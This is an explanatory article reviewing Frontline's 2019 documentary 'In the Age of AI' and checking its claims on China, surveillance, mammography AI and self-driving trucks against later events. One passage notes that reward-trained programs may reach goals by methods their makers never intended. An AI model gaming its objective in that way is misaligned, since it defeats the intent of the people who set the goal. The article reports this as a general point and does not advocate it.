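# "In the Age of AI", the 2019 PBS Frontline documentary

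## What is "In the Age of AI", and who speaks in it?

Frontline's *In the Age of AI* is a documentary about artificial intelligence and its effects on work, privacy and the rivalry between the United States and China. PBS, the US public-television network, first broadcast it on 5 November 2019. Frontline is the network's investigative documentary series, which the Boston station WGBH has produced since 1983. The film lasts an hour and 54 minutes, while most Frontline films last an hour.

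David Fanning, who founded Frontline and ran it until 2015, wrote, produced and directed the film with Neil Docherty. Frontline produced it with Five O'Clock Films. Will Lyman, the series' regular narrator, reads the commentary. The listed funders are public television stations, the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, the MacArthur, Ford, Abrams and Park foundations, a family trust and a fund of private donors, with no technology companies among them.

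The film came out three years before ChatGPT, and nobody in it uses a chatbot to write. The AI it shows recognises faces, predicts who will repay a loan and steers trucks.

At the start, the narrator introduces five stories. The first is set among the Beijing start-ups that are meant to make China the world leader in AI by 2030. The second is about the promise of the technology, and shows a self-driving truck on an interstate highway and a computer that reads mammograms. The third, much of it set in Michigan, is about automation, the use of machines or software to do work that people were paid to do. The fourth is about what the scholar Shoshana Zuboff calls surveillance capitalism, a business model that collects data on people's behaviour and sells predictions of what they will do. The fifth returns to China to cover street cameras and the camps for Uighurs, a mostly Muslim people, in the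 north-western region of Xinjiang.

The documentary presents China first as a competitor and at the end as a police state, and covers Google and Facebook in between. This order encourages viewers to compare Chinese state surveillance with surveillance by American companies. Frontline (2019) made the same comparison in a press release of 31 October, calling the American kind "more hidden".

### The Chinese "sponsor"

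The credits for the production team in China include the entry "Sponsor: Chinese Association for Radio, Film & TV". "Sponsor" here more likely means a host, which foreign crews in China generally need, than a funder, since the list of funders includes no Chinese body.

China's Foreign Ministry requires visiting reporters to have an invitation letter and a programme that states the places and subject in advance, according to the English text in the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Procedures for Foreign Reporters to Apply for Short-term News Coverage* (2007). Under the Beijing Municipal Government's *Journalists Guide in Beijing*, a crew can bring in equipment on its host's letter of guarantee if customs accepts that host; other crews need a bank's guarantee or must leave a deposit. Foreigners who come as film-makers rather than journalists may not produce a documentary in China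 independently, according to a lawyer's summary, Law and Border's *Jumping through Hoops*. Hosting is therefore routine. Screen Global Production's *China*, a guide for producers, reports that a single Chinese corporation has worked with foreign media companies on hundreds of documentaries. In *Avoiding a Beijing Surprise*, Roberts recalls from his work as a sound recordist that a Discovery crew could enter some places only through a government-affiliated liaison company, and that one of those permissions took a seven-hour dinner.

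The sponsor was probably CARFTE, whose full name differs from the credit by one word. CARFTE's short profile, *The Chinese Association for Radio, Film and TV Exchanges*, dates its founding to 1993 and describes it as a non-profit association of broadcasters and production companies that arranges exchanges with other countries. One of its aims is to raise the influence of Chinese culture abroad. It is unclear what CARFTE did for Fanning and Docherty. There is no evidence that it had a say in the content, for which WGBH declares itself "solely responsible", and it is hard to imagine CARFTE wanting the Xinjiang story told as the film tells it. A host and a declared itinerary can affect what a crew gets to see, but this is true for foreign crews in China generally.

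### Go, Breakout and deep learning

All five stories depend on one technique, deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data so that they find patterns nobody programmed in. A neural network is a web of simple computing units loosely modelled on brain cells. Fanning and Docherty explain deep learning through two games.

The documentary opens with Go, the ancient Chinese board game. In Seoul in 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, played Lee Sedol, the South Korean champion, who had said that AI had not yet caught up with human intuition. AlphaGo won four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to one commentator but turned out to be brilliant. The narrator explains that the program started with the rules of Go and a database of past games, and that its designers built it to teach itself. Nicholas Thompson, then editor-in-chief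 of Wired, adds that it studied human games and came up with moves humans had not thought of.

The narrator later uses Breakout as an example of deep learning. In this Atari video game, the player slides a bat to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. DeepMind's scientists set a program to play it in 2013 and, according to the narrator, gave it only the goal of winning. After 100 games it could hit the ball and break bricks. After 300 it played better than a person. After 500 it had learned to dig a tunnel up one side of the wall and send the ball through, so that a single hit broke many bricks from behind.

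For a newcomer, the tunnel is about as good a picture of machine learning as television could offer, but the film never separates two quite different ways a program can learn. In the first, people give the program many examples with the right answers attached, and it adjusts itself until its own answers match. Regina Barzilay, the computer scientist behind the mammogram project, describes this method when she talks of hundreds of thousands of images "where the outcome is known". The second is trial and reward, which researchers call reinforcement learning. The program acts without being shown a right answer, receives a score and comes to favour whatever scored well.

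The Breakout program, as the narrator describes it, learns by reward. AlphaGo, which started with records of human play and then taught itself, seems to combine learning from examples with learning by reward. "Deep learning" refers to the kind of network, which can learn either way. No speaker points this out, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who developed the technique, mixes the two in a single answer. He says computers must acquire knowledge from examples, just as children learn by trying things and seeing what works. The press release also mixes them, describing algorithms that need both "enough data" and "a specific goal".

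The distinction would have helped explain the worries that fill the second half of the film. A program that learns from examples will repeat the patterns in its records, including the faults. One that learns by reward may reach its goal by a method its makers never considered. DeepMind was pleased with the tunnel, but makers will not always like the method their program finds.

The narrator makes a smaller mistake in the second sentence, saying that Go has more possible "moves" than there are atoms in the universe. A Go board has 361 points, so a player never has more than a few hundred moves to choose from. The number of possible positions does exceed the number of atoms.

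### The speakers

About three dozen people speak at some length, most of them in interviews.

| Group | Who they are |
|---|---|
| AI scientists and a doctor who works with them | Kai-Fu Lee; Yoshua Bengio (University of Montreal); Pedro Domingos (University of Washington); Regina Barzilay (MIT); Jerry Kaplan, also an entrepreneur; Constance Lehman (Massachusetts General Hospital) |
| Chinese founders and executives | Cao Xudong (Momenta, self-driving cars); Jiao Ke (Smart Finance, loans by phone); Wu Wenhao (Megvii, facial recognition); Ren Zhengfei (Huawei, telecoms) |
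| Executives and a banker in the US | Alex Rodrigues (Embark, self-driving trucks); Brad Smith (Microsoft); Mike Cicco (FANUC America, robots); Steven Berkenfeld (investment banker) |
| Critics of the technology companies | Shoshana Zuboff (Harvard); Roger McNamee, an early Facebook investor; Alastair Mactaggart, a privacy campaigner; Kate Crawford (AI Now Institute); Amy Webb (Future Today Institute) |
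| Researchers on work and the economy | Andrew McAfee (MIT); Carl Frey (Oxford); Steve Viscelli (University of Pennsylvania); Mike Hicks and Emily Wornell (Ball State University); Molly Kinder (New America) |
| Journalists and China scholars | Nicholas Thompson (Wired); Paul Mozur (The New York Times); Orville Schell (Asia Society); Xiao Qiang (UC Berkeley) |
| Human rights advocates | Sophie Richardson (Human Rights Watch); Nury Turkel (Uyghur Human Rights Project) |
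| People in Michigan | Shawn Cumbee, a trucker, and his wife Hope, who has driven trucks too; Harry Cripps, an autoworker and union president; Steve Lamb (United Way); Emily Yeager, a social worker |

Some groups speak from more first-hand knowledge than others. The Cumbees and Cripps talk about their own pay and their own town, and Hope Cumbee's figures are among the most exact in the film. She says they take in $150,000 a year, spend $100,000 of it on fuel, and have about $22,000 left after repairs and upkeep. Almost everyone who speaks from inside China runs a company. The narrator reports that "some say" the Chinese public likes social credit, the government and commercial schemes that record people's conduct and reward or punish it, but no ordinary Chinese citizen appears in the film to agree or disagree. Advocates abroad make the case against the camps, including Turkel, who speaks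 at a demonstration in Washington.

Google is the most conspicuous absence. The narrator says that the company and its former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, declined interviews. Schmidt appears only in a 2010 clip, joking that Google can "more or less guess" what people are thinking. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Jeff Bezos of Amazon also appear only in footage of public events. Zuboff and McNamee's account of how these companies make money therefore goes almost unanswered. The one exception is a line of narration reporting the companies' claim that they use smart speaker recordings to improve the product, not to target advertisements. DeepMind supplied archive material, but none of its scientists explains AlphaGo. The filmmakers also interviewed no one whose main field was alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend.

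### Kai-Fu Lee

Lee speaks in all five stories except the one about AI's promise. He was born in Taiwan, and his parents sent him to high school in Tennessee. He wrote his doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University on computer speech recognition, which led him to Apple. An old television clip shows him there at 31, telling a computer called Casper to copy, paste and change the type to 72-point italic. He moved to Microsoft's research arm in Asia, then ran Google's business in China, and founded Sinovation, a venture capital fund in Beijing, about ten years before the film.

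Kai-Fu Lee is well suited to the large role Fanning and Docherty give him. He commentated on Lee Sedol's match, has worked for three of the big American companies, and now backs their Chinese rivals. He also discusses AI's harms, predicting that it will threaten about half of all jobs, though he dismisses the idea of machines enslaving people. His ideas shape the narration too. In the opening minutes the narrator states as fact that AI will divide the world between "two AI superpowers", but only near the end identifies that idea as the premise of Lee's new book, *AI Superpowers*.

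Lee has a large financial interest in AI, and the film is fairly open about it. On camera he counts six "unicorns", companies worth at least $1 billion, among Sinovation's AI holdings. The narrator says that Lee makes a great deal of money from AI but, unlike most of his colleagues, is frank about the downside. Lee says that most of about 40 AI investments do not affect jobs, but that he could list seven or eight that would clearly displace workers.

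The narrator mentions Lee's investment in Megvii when the film introduces the company as a success story, and returns to it in the closing minutes, after the Commerce Department has put Megvii on the US trade blacklist. Lee says he has reduced his stake and does not speak for the company. When the film-makers ask about governments that use AI for social control, he replies that it is a tricky issue and that "every country will be tempted" to go too far. Earlier in the film, the narrator says Lee is careful to avoid criticising the Chinese government.

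This is more disclosure than many expert witnesses get on television, but it tends to appear apart from the statements it bears on. When Lee calls China the best place to put AI to use because it has the most data, nobody reminds the audience that his fund does better if investors believe him. The transcript introduces him as an "AI scientist" and identifies him as "CEO, Sinovation Ventures" only in the passage on inequality. The film also pays admiring visits to two other Chinese start-ups, Momenta and Smart Finance, and the narrator does not say whether Sinovation owned shares in either. Lee is well placed to explain how the Chinese industry works, but he is closer to an advocate when he describes how strong it is.

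### Reception

The film received one of Frontline's 15 nominations for the 2020 News and Documentary Emmy Awards (Blatt, 2020, *FRONTLINE Nominated for 15 Emmy Awards*). It competed as a business and economic documentary rather than a science and technology one, which suits it because it covers wages and markets much more than algorithms. The award went to "The Myth of the Medallion", an episode of The New York Times' series *The Weekly*, according to the list the Emmys published.

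Teachers can find the documentary in more than one catalogue. AI4K12's *In the Age of AI*, an entry in a collection of resources for teaching AI, calls it thoughtful and recommends it for high school and up, and Boise State University's *In the Age of AI* links to it. Neither listing shows how many classes have watched it. Frontline released an audio version eight days after the broadcast, and PBS International's *In the Age of AI* offers the film to foreign broadcasters as one two-hour programme or two one-hour programmes.

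Reviews are hard to find. A short one on a religious website, Journey with Jesus' *In the Age of AI*, recommends the film to non-technical people as an "excellent if terrifying introduction". The reviewer came away believing that trucks with no drivers were "already here" and that computers could predict breast cancer with near-perfect accuracy. The film supports neither belief. Embark's truck has a driver in the cab, and Barzilay and Lehman don't claim anything close to perfect accuracy. One review is weak evidence, but it suggests that a general viewer could easily mistake a demonstration for a finished product.

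Reliable viewing figures for the film are even harder to find. Frontline reported for 2025 that its YouTube channel had more than 3.2 million subscribers and more than 190 videos with at least a million views each. Those totals cover the whole series, so they don't show how many people watched this film.

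## What did it say about China, and how has that held up?

"In the Age of AI" argues that AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol shocked the Chinese government, which then drew up a plan to catch up with the United States in AI by 2025 and lead the world by 2030. In the film's account, young founders and venture capitalists then built companies very fast, helped by data from a billion smartphone users.

### The "Sputnik moment" and the 2017 plan

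Paul Mozur of The New York Times says the Go match had an effect on Beijing similar to that of Sputnik, the 1957 Soviet satellite that frightened the United States into spending heavily on science. Kai-Fu Lee says China's big push in AI began with the match.

This is only partly right. In May 2016, two months after the match, Chinese ministries issued a three-year plan for AI. Its purpose was to carry out a 2015 policy of the State Council, China's cabinet, according to the opening lines of CSET's English translation, *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. So officials were interested in AI before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. That match and AlphaGo's defeat of Ke Jie, China's best player, in May 2017 may well have made the subject more urgent. But when the State Council published a larger plan that July, it gave the broader reason that developed countries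 were making AI a national strategy.

The narrator says Xi Jinping announced the plan in 2017 to an audience of foreign diplomats. The clip comes from *President Xi's speech at opening of Belt and Road forum* (2017), which he gave on 14 May. In it, Xi calls for closer cooperation in "frontier areas" and lists AI alongside nanotechnology and quantum computing (*Full text of President Xi Jinping's keynote speech*, 2017). The State Council set the plan's target dates, which differ from the narrator's, in a document released on 20 July, which Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) translated in *Full Translation*.

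| Year | The narrator's version | The State Council's goal |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Not mentioned | Keep in step with the most advanced countries; core AI industry above 150 billion yuan |
| 2025 | Catch up with the US | Major breakthroughs in theory; some technologies and applications lead the world; industry above 400 billion yuan |
| 2030 | Lead the world | Theory, technology and applications at world-leading levels; industry above 1 trillion yuan |

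Officials meant to catch up five years earlier than the narrator says. Translations of the 2030 goal also differ slightly. Creemers and colleagues translate it as China becoming "the world's primary AI innovation center", while *人工智能规划* (2017), a summary in the state newspaper China Daily, has "one of the major" centres. The Chinese adjective can mean either. Since the same sentence includes the goal of reaching world-leading levels across the board, "lead the world" is a fair summary.

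The State Council was also franker about China's position than anyone in the film. It named "massive data resources" as a strength, but said the country lacked core algorithms and high-end chips, among other things. Fanning and Docherty included the data advantage but not these shortages.

### "The new Saudi Arabia"

Lee argues that China's data gives it an advantage, and says that if data is the new oil, "China is the new Saudi Arabia". He says China has three to four times as many users as the United States, 50 times the mobile payments, 10 times the food deliveries and 300 times the shared bicycle rides. He puts the total at "maybe 10 times more data", and thinks having more data matters more than how brilliant the researcher is.

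The film's best example is Smart Finance, the phone-loan company. Its app takes about eight seconds to decide on a loan and weighs 5,000 features of the applicant, where a bank might use ten. One feature is the phone's battery, because people who let it run low are more likely to default. Lee's argument works well here, because a lender with millions of past loans, each marked as repaid or not, can find patterns that a lender with few records would miss. His argument also works well for face recognition.

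It works less well for AI in general. Lee gives no source for his ratios, and it is hard to see how bicycle rides and dinner orders could be combined into a single ratio of ten. Data for one task is also often useless for another, as food delivery records are for teaching a program to write essays. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the most important AI systems were language models, whose makers trained them mainly on public text, so China's payment records hardly helped.

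This affected Lee directly because he had founded a language-model company, 01.AI. In a May 2024 interview, he said that China had not yet had a "ChatGPT moment" because none of its chatbots had been good enough (Fortune, 2024). The Wire China printed a joke, which its teller called apocryphal, about a senior official who calls Lee to ask how the Americans came up with ChatGPT if China was going to be the AI superpower.

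Lee has since revised the argument. In *Open vs. closed AI models*, an interview with the consulting firm Capgemini, he says that China's data advantage belonged to "AI 1.0", and that the advantage shifted with language models because so much of the good text on the internet was in English. He thinks China's advantage is now returning through audio, video and data from the physical world, partly because people in China mind being recorded less than Europeans or Americans do. His forecast may prove right for robots, but he has a commercial interest in it because he sells Chinese AI.

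Lee's claim about researchers has held up less well. He told Capgemini that Chinese companies have stayed close to American ones through "rigorous engineering efficiency", and gave DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of language models, as the best-known example. DeepSeek's success owes much more to clever researchers than to a large amount of Chinese data.

### Chips, and the gap in 2026

The film says very little about computing power. Training a large language model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. The narrator mentions the issue once, near the end, when he says Chinese companies are "beginning to have difficulty accessing American technology". The omission is understandable for 2019, when models were far smaller, but it turned out to be the most important gap in the film's account of China. In October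 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to the country. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan attributes Chinese labs' lack of computing power to those controls and a shortage of capital. Lee says Chinese companies spend less than a tenth as much on training as the top American ones.

Chinese developers coped by renting American chips in data centres abroad and by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Both became harder in the autumn of 2026, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences and is meant to keep Chinese companies from using large amounts of American computing power overseas. OpenAI and Anthropic have also improved their defences against distillation.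 Z.AI missed its November date for its next flagship model, partly for that reason. Moonshot, another leading developer, expects the wait between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. These details come from unnamed insiders.

Most estimates that measure the gap in months put China a little over half a year behind the US. Epoch AI, a research group, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In April 2026 the US government's testing centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). The centre has an obvious national interest, but its figure is close to the others. Lee's own estimate is six to nine months.

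Other figures make the gap look almost closed. Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7%, citing Stanford University's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October. The Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July. It also quoted a Johns Hopkins scholar who called the American lead "narrow and fragile".

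Percentages of this kind can mislead. On Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, Google's best model had 1,527 points in the third week of November. Kimi K3, the highest-placed Chinese model, had 1,488 and ranked 22nd, according to the technology site IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). The difference is 2.6%, but that percentage means very little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. A lead of 39 points means that voters would prefer Google's model about 56 times in 100, a difference many people would hardly notice on everyday questions.

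American models are clearly ahead of Chinese ones on harder tasks. British and American government testers had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5 (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In late October, the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its general index so that 60% of it used private questions or answers. The top American model's lead over the best open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download, grew from three points to 12. The American model scored 58 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had not yet been released, scored 46. The lead may have grown because Chinese developers had tuned their models more closely to public tests,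 but the new index also contains harder tasks.

China therefore did not catch up with the United States by 2025, which was the goal as the narrator described it. It arguably met the State Council's actual goal for that year, to lead in some technologies, since most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (Brookings, 2026) also says that China leads in "physical AI", meaning robots and other machines. China could still meet its goal for 2030, and the main reason to doubt that it will is the shortage of chips that the State Council admitted to in 2017.

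Momenta, the driverless-car start-up, was a good choice of company to film. Its founder, Cao Xudong, rides around a Beijing ring road in a car that steers itself, and says machines will surpass human drivers "in the end". Momenta has since become a major supplier of driver-assistance software, with General Motors and Toyota among its investors, and in 2025 it agreed to provide robotaxis for Uber outside China and the United States. But most of its business has come from systems that help a human driver, and surpassing human drivers has taken longer than the scene suggests. Lee expected America to be the first to deploy driverless cars and China perhaps the first to make them common. He was right about America, where Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

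### Cameras and social credit

The film's attitude to Chinese technology changes when it shows a street crossing in Shenzhen. Cameras there pick out jaywalkers, a public screen displays them to shame them, and facial recognition makes it possible to fine them instantly. The narrator later cites a projection that China would have more than 600 million cameras by 2020. Xiao Qiang of Berkeley describes Sharp Eyes, a project to put cameras on every major street and in every village.

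The projection was probably somewhat high. A month after the broadcast, the research firm IHS Markit expected about a billion surveillance cameras worldwide by the end of 2021, with a little over half of them in China. The systems also didn't always work. In 2018, one in the city of Ningbo displayed a well-known businesswoman, Dong Mingzhu, as a jaywalker after a camera caught her face in an advertisement on a passing bus. But China was clearly moving toward more surveillance, and the government had been open about it. In the 2017 plan, the State Council wrote that AI would play "an irreplaceable role in effectively maintaining social stability".

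The narrator moves from the jaywalkers to social credit. He says critics warn that the government and some companies are building a national database out of dozens of local experiments. A high score can bring cheaper bus fares, and a low one can lead to a travel ban. Xiao says the government wants to compute "a single number or set of number" for each citizen, but adds that "there is no final system being implemented".

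China never created such a national score. Vincent Brussee, in his book *Social Credit* (2023), and Jeremy Daum, a Yale legal scholar who translates Chinese regulations, have both argued that Western reporting combined several different things into a single system that didn't exist. The central government mostly built blacklists and compliance records, which targeted companies more than individuals. Some towns gave residents points, usually with small rewards. In December 2020, the State Council told local officials to punish people only where a law allowed it. Ant Group's Sesame Credit was a separate commercial score that customers chose to join.

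Chinese courts do bar people from planes and fast trains, but for disobeying court judgments rather than for having a low score. The courts keep a list of these people, who most often have failed to pay a debt. By the end of 2018 the authorities had blocked 17.5 million attempts to buy air tickets. The penalty is harsh, and a list can be as unjust as a score, but this system is quite different from a computer that rates a citizen's whole life.

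The narrator remarks that "some say" the public likes social credit, and there is more evidence for this than the film gives. Genia Kostka, a political scientist in Berlin, surveyed about 2,200 Chinese internet users in 2018, and around 80% approved of social credit. The true figure could be lower, because people in a one-party state may hesitate to criticise a government programme.

### Xinjiang and Megvii

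The narrator calls Xinjiang "the test lab for the surveillance state". After riots in 2009, the authorities brought in more police and much more technology. Sophie Richardson of Human Rights Watch says the authorities are detaining up to a million Turkic Muslims without any legal basis. She says they also collect information on which language people speak at home, whether they talk to relatives abroad and how often they pray. Nury Turkel describes bar codes on people's doors and compulsory software on their phones. The narrator also cites reports of torture and deaths in the detention camps.

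Later investigations support most of this. In August 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity and found the accounts of torture credible. It did not confirm the figure of a million, but judged that the camps had held a substantial proportion of the region's Uighurs and other Muslims between 2017 and 2019. The Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial panel in London with no legal power, went further in 2021, finding both crimes against humanity and genocide, the latter because the state had forced down Uighur births. No international court has ruled on the matter.

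China rejects all of these findings. It calls the camps vocational training centres that fought extremism under Chinese law, and dismissed the UN assessment as based on lies by anti-China forces. In December 2019, a month after the broadcast, Xinjiang's governor said all the trainees had "graduated". The UN office could not verify this, and noted a sharp rise in prison sentences in the region over the same years.

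The film's account is weaker on the AI itself. The narrator says surveillance data "feeds an AI system" that the government claims can predict who is prone to terrorism. Earlier in 2019, Human Rights Watch had reverse-engineered a police app connected to that system. It found that officials typed in a great deal of information by hand, and that the system appeared to use simple rules, such as flagging a driver whose car was registered to someone else. Deep learning was useful for recognising faces and number plates, but the decision to detain people on such grounds was political and needed no advanced technology. A viewer who has just watched the film's section on AlphaGo could easily think that a similar program chose the detainees.

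Megvii, the facial-recognition company in which Lee had invested, connects Xinjiang to the start-ups in the film's first story. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put it and seven other technology companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that restricts sales of American technology to them. Megvii called this "a misunderstanding of our company and our technology". The complaint had some basis. Human Rights Watch had named Megvii in its report on the police app, then corrected the report because the company's code in the app did not seem to have been in use.

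But in December 2020 The Washington Post described a Huawei document about a test of Megvii's software on Huawei equipment. The test included an alarm for Uighur faces. Huawei said the system had never gone into real use, and Megvii said it did not design products to single out ethnic groups. A year later the US Treasury barred Americans from investing in Megvii. The company had planned to sell shares in Hong Kong and then in Shanghai, and it withdrew the Shanghai application in late 2024. The sanctions probably hurt the company, but facial recognition had also become cheap, and many companies were selling it. Megvii, the film's "world leader", is no longer one of the companies people have in mind when they discuss Chinese AI.

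### Huawei and a world split in two

Turkel warns that China is promoting its methods to other governments, and the film connects this to the Belt and Road Initiative, Beijing's programme of loans and construction abroad. In Mozur's example, a Chinese company builds a dam and then offers, for perhaps $300 million, a network of cameras and a centre where police can watch the footage. He adds that these are mostly ordinary cameras with people at the screens, "not the kind of high-level AI stuff yet".

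Amy Webb makes a less careful claim, that 58 countries are starting to plug into China's vision of AI behind a "Bamboo Curtain", "to the exclusion of us in the West". Her number is plausible, but she is probably wrong about the exclusion. In a 2019 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Steven Feldstein counted 75 countries using AI surveillance. Chinese companies supplied 63 of them and American companies 32, so at least 20 were buying from both.

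Nicholas Thompson fears that every country will have to choose between a Chinese and an American technology sector, as in the Cold War. Huawei is the film's main example. The United States suspected that Beijing could use the company's 5G equipment to spy, and had Canada arrest Huawei's finance director, Meng Wanzhou, over business with Iran. Orville Schell argues that no Chinese company could refuse a request for help from the Communist Party. China's 2017 intelligence law supports his argument, since it obliges organisations to assist the security services, although Washington has published little evidence that Huawei has done so.

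Several governments did choose, including Britain, which decided in 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks by the end of 2027. That same year the United States cut the company off from chips made with American technology, and its phone sales collapsed. Meng went home in 2021 after a deal with American prosecutors. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, says in the film that "there's no way the U.S. can crush us", and so far he has been right. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip made in China, and its revenue for 2024 came close to its 2020 record. It now also makes AI chips, which Chinese developers need because of the American controls.

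By 2026 the split had gone furthest in hardware. The United States restricts the sale of chips to China, and has adopted rules against Chinese software in connected cars from the 2027 model year. AI models move between the two countries much more easily, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. Fortune (2025) found developers in Asia building on Chinese models, while many American and European executives preferred the performance and safeguards of American ones. Many American start-ups use Chinese models too, the subject of ThePrint's *How much of Silicon Valley is built on Chinese AI?*, so users do not divide neatly into two blocs. Shao and Graylin (2026), in *Has the AI race shifted*, ask whether the real contest is now between open and closed models rather than between two countries.

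Lee expects the AI market to resemble the phone market. Closed American models would earn most of the profit, as the iPhone does, and cheap open models, many of them Chinese, would reach far more people, as Android does. He estimates that Chinese models cost a sixth to a tenth as much as American ones, which matters a great deal in India or Indonesia. A company could then switch suppliers in an afternoon, and few countries would need to commit permanently to one side. Choosing the chips and data centres that run the models is harder, and the American rule of November 2026 has made it harder still.

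## What did it predict for medicine and work, and what happened?

The film's main example of AI doing good is a breast cancer project. Regina Barzilay learned in 2014 that she had the disease, and her doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital couldn't answer some basic questions about it. She thought a computer could find answers in the hospital's old records, and she and Constance Lehman, the head of breast imaging there, began the slow work of getting access to them.

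### How a program learns from old mammograms

The mammogram program learns from images labeled with whether the woman developed cancer within five years. It produces a probability for each image, and when that is far from the right answer, the training software slightly changes the numbers inside the network. The researchers then test the program on women whose images were not used in training. The program can use differences too faint for a radiologist to notice.

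The result Lehman describes in the film came from a simpler program. She, Barzilay and the radiologist Manisha Bahl led a study of high-risk lesions, patches of abnormal cells that sometimes turn out to be cancer when a surgeon removes them. Lehman credits "deep learning and machine learning", but according to MIT News' *Using artificial intelligence to improve early breast cancer detection*, the team used a random forest, an older method that combines the votes of many simple decision trees. The model did not use the mammogram images, which the team left for future work. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *Machine Learning Identifies Breast Lesions Likely to Become Cancer* (2017), the model's inputs included the patient's age, the type of lesion and the words in the pathology report, where "severely atypical" turned out to be a warning sign.

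The team had 1,006 lesions, 115 of them cancerous. They trained the model on two-thirds of the lesions and tested it on the other 335, classifying any lesion with an estimated cancer risk above 5% as a case for surgery.

| Lesions in the test | Surgery | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 38 that were cancer | 37 | 1 |
| 297 that were not | 206 | 91 |

The model would have avoided 91 needless operations, about 31% of the total, and missed one cancer. RSNA's summary wrongly calls it "accurate in 97 percent of its predictions". It caught 97% of the cancers, but only 128 of its 335 predictions, or 38%, were correct. The 38% is less bad than it sounds because a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary operation, and the team set the threshold accordingly. But operating on everyone would have caught every cancer, so the model's benefit is the 91 operations avoided. With only 38 cancers in the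 test, the true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 86%.

Lehman expected radiologists at her hospital to start using the model within a year. The model doesn't seem to have spread much further. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Malignant Upgrade* (Ferre and Kuzmiak, 2025) found only three studies of this kind that met its criteria, each using old records from a single hospital.

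### What has reached clinics

The image-reading program that Barzilay describes on camera did better. It became Mirai, a deep learning model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years from her mammogram. Yala, Mikhael and colleagues, in *Toward robust mammography-based models for breast cancer risk*, tested it on patients from Lehman's hospital. Mirai rated as high-risk 41.5% of the women who developed cancer within five years, compared with 22.9% for a standard model based on questionnaires. This is a large improvement, although Mirai still missed more than half of these women.

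Chung, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*, used Mirai at a hospital that serves many uninsured patients. It flagged 525 of 4,145 women, including 17 of the 25 whose screening found cancer. On certain days the hospital offered flagged women an immediate reading, and 100 accepted. For those who needed further imaging, the median wait to complete it was about an hour and a quarter, compared with 35 days for flagged women on other days. Most of that gain came from letting these women skip the queue, which the hospital could manage because Mirai flagged a small enough group. MIT Jameel Clinic's *Personalizing the future of breast cancer screening* lists 136 hospitals in 33 countries, though some seem to have only tested the model.

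Lehman founded a company, Clairity, to sell a similar tool. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, authorised it in 2025 (Applied Radiology's *FDA Clears First AI Tool to Predict 5-Year Breast Cancer Risk*, 2025). The first patient received a score in February 2026 (Imaging Technology News, 2026). Influential American screening guidelines then added AI risk scores and set the threshold for increased risk at 1.7% over five years (AuntMinnie's *NCCN updates breast cancer screening guidelines*). In November the FDA cleared a competitor for 3D mammograms (Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears DeepHealth's AI that Can Predict Five-Year Breast Cancer Risk*, 2026).

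Nobody has yet shown that these scores save lives. *Even if AI can improve breast cancer risk prediction* (Schwitzer, 2026) collects doctors' objections to Clairity's test, which one company sells directly to women for $249. A high score may lead to more scans and biopsies, some for slow-growing cancers that would never have killed anyone, and a low score may persuade a woman to skip screening. A trial listed in Veeva's *Mirai MRI validation of AI models for breast cancer risk* will give 400 high-risk women an extra MRI scan, but it has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the scores save lives either.

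The evidence is stronger for AI that helps radiologists find cancers already present, a use Lehman mentions only briefly. In a Swedish randomised trial of about 80,000 women, AI support found one more cancer per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. Lehman says in the film that AI is "going to change the face of breast cancer", which she says kills 40,000 American women a year. The American Cancer Society's estimate for 2025 was about 42,000. Her prediction has not yet been borne out, though tools that reached patients in 2026 could hardly have changed the number of deaths yet.

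### Trucks with nobody inside

Self-driving trucks are the film's other example of AI's promise and its first example of a threat to jobs. Alex Rodrigues, the 24-year-old head of Embark, says trucks will carry freight with no one inside them in "less than half a decade". He expects to halve his customers' shipping costs, partly because a driverless truck can run all day, while American law limits a human driver to 11 hours. He also argues that self-driving is the only way to end road deaths, since drivers cause more than 90% of crashes. But a federal study that reported a similar figure, 94%, warned that it recorded the last failure before a crash and did not assign blame. A computer driver can also make mistakes.

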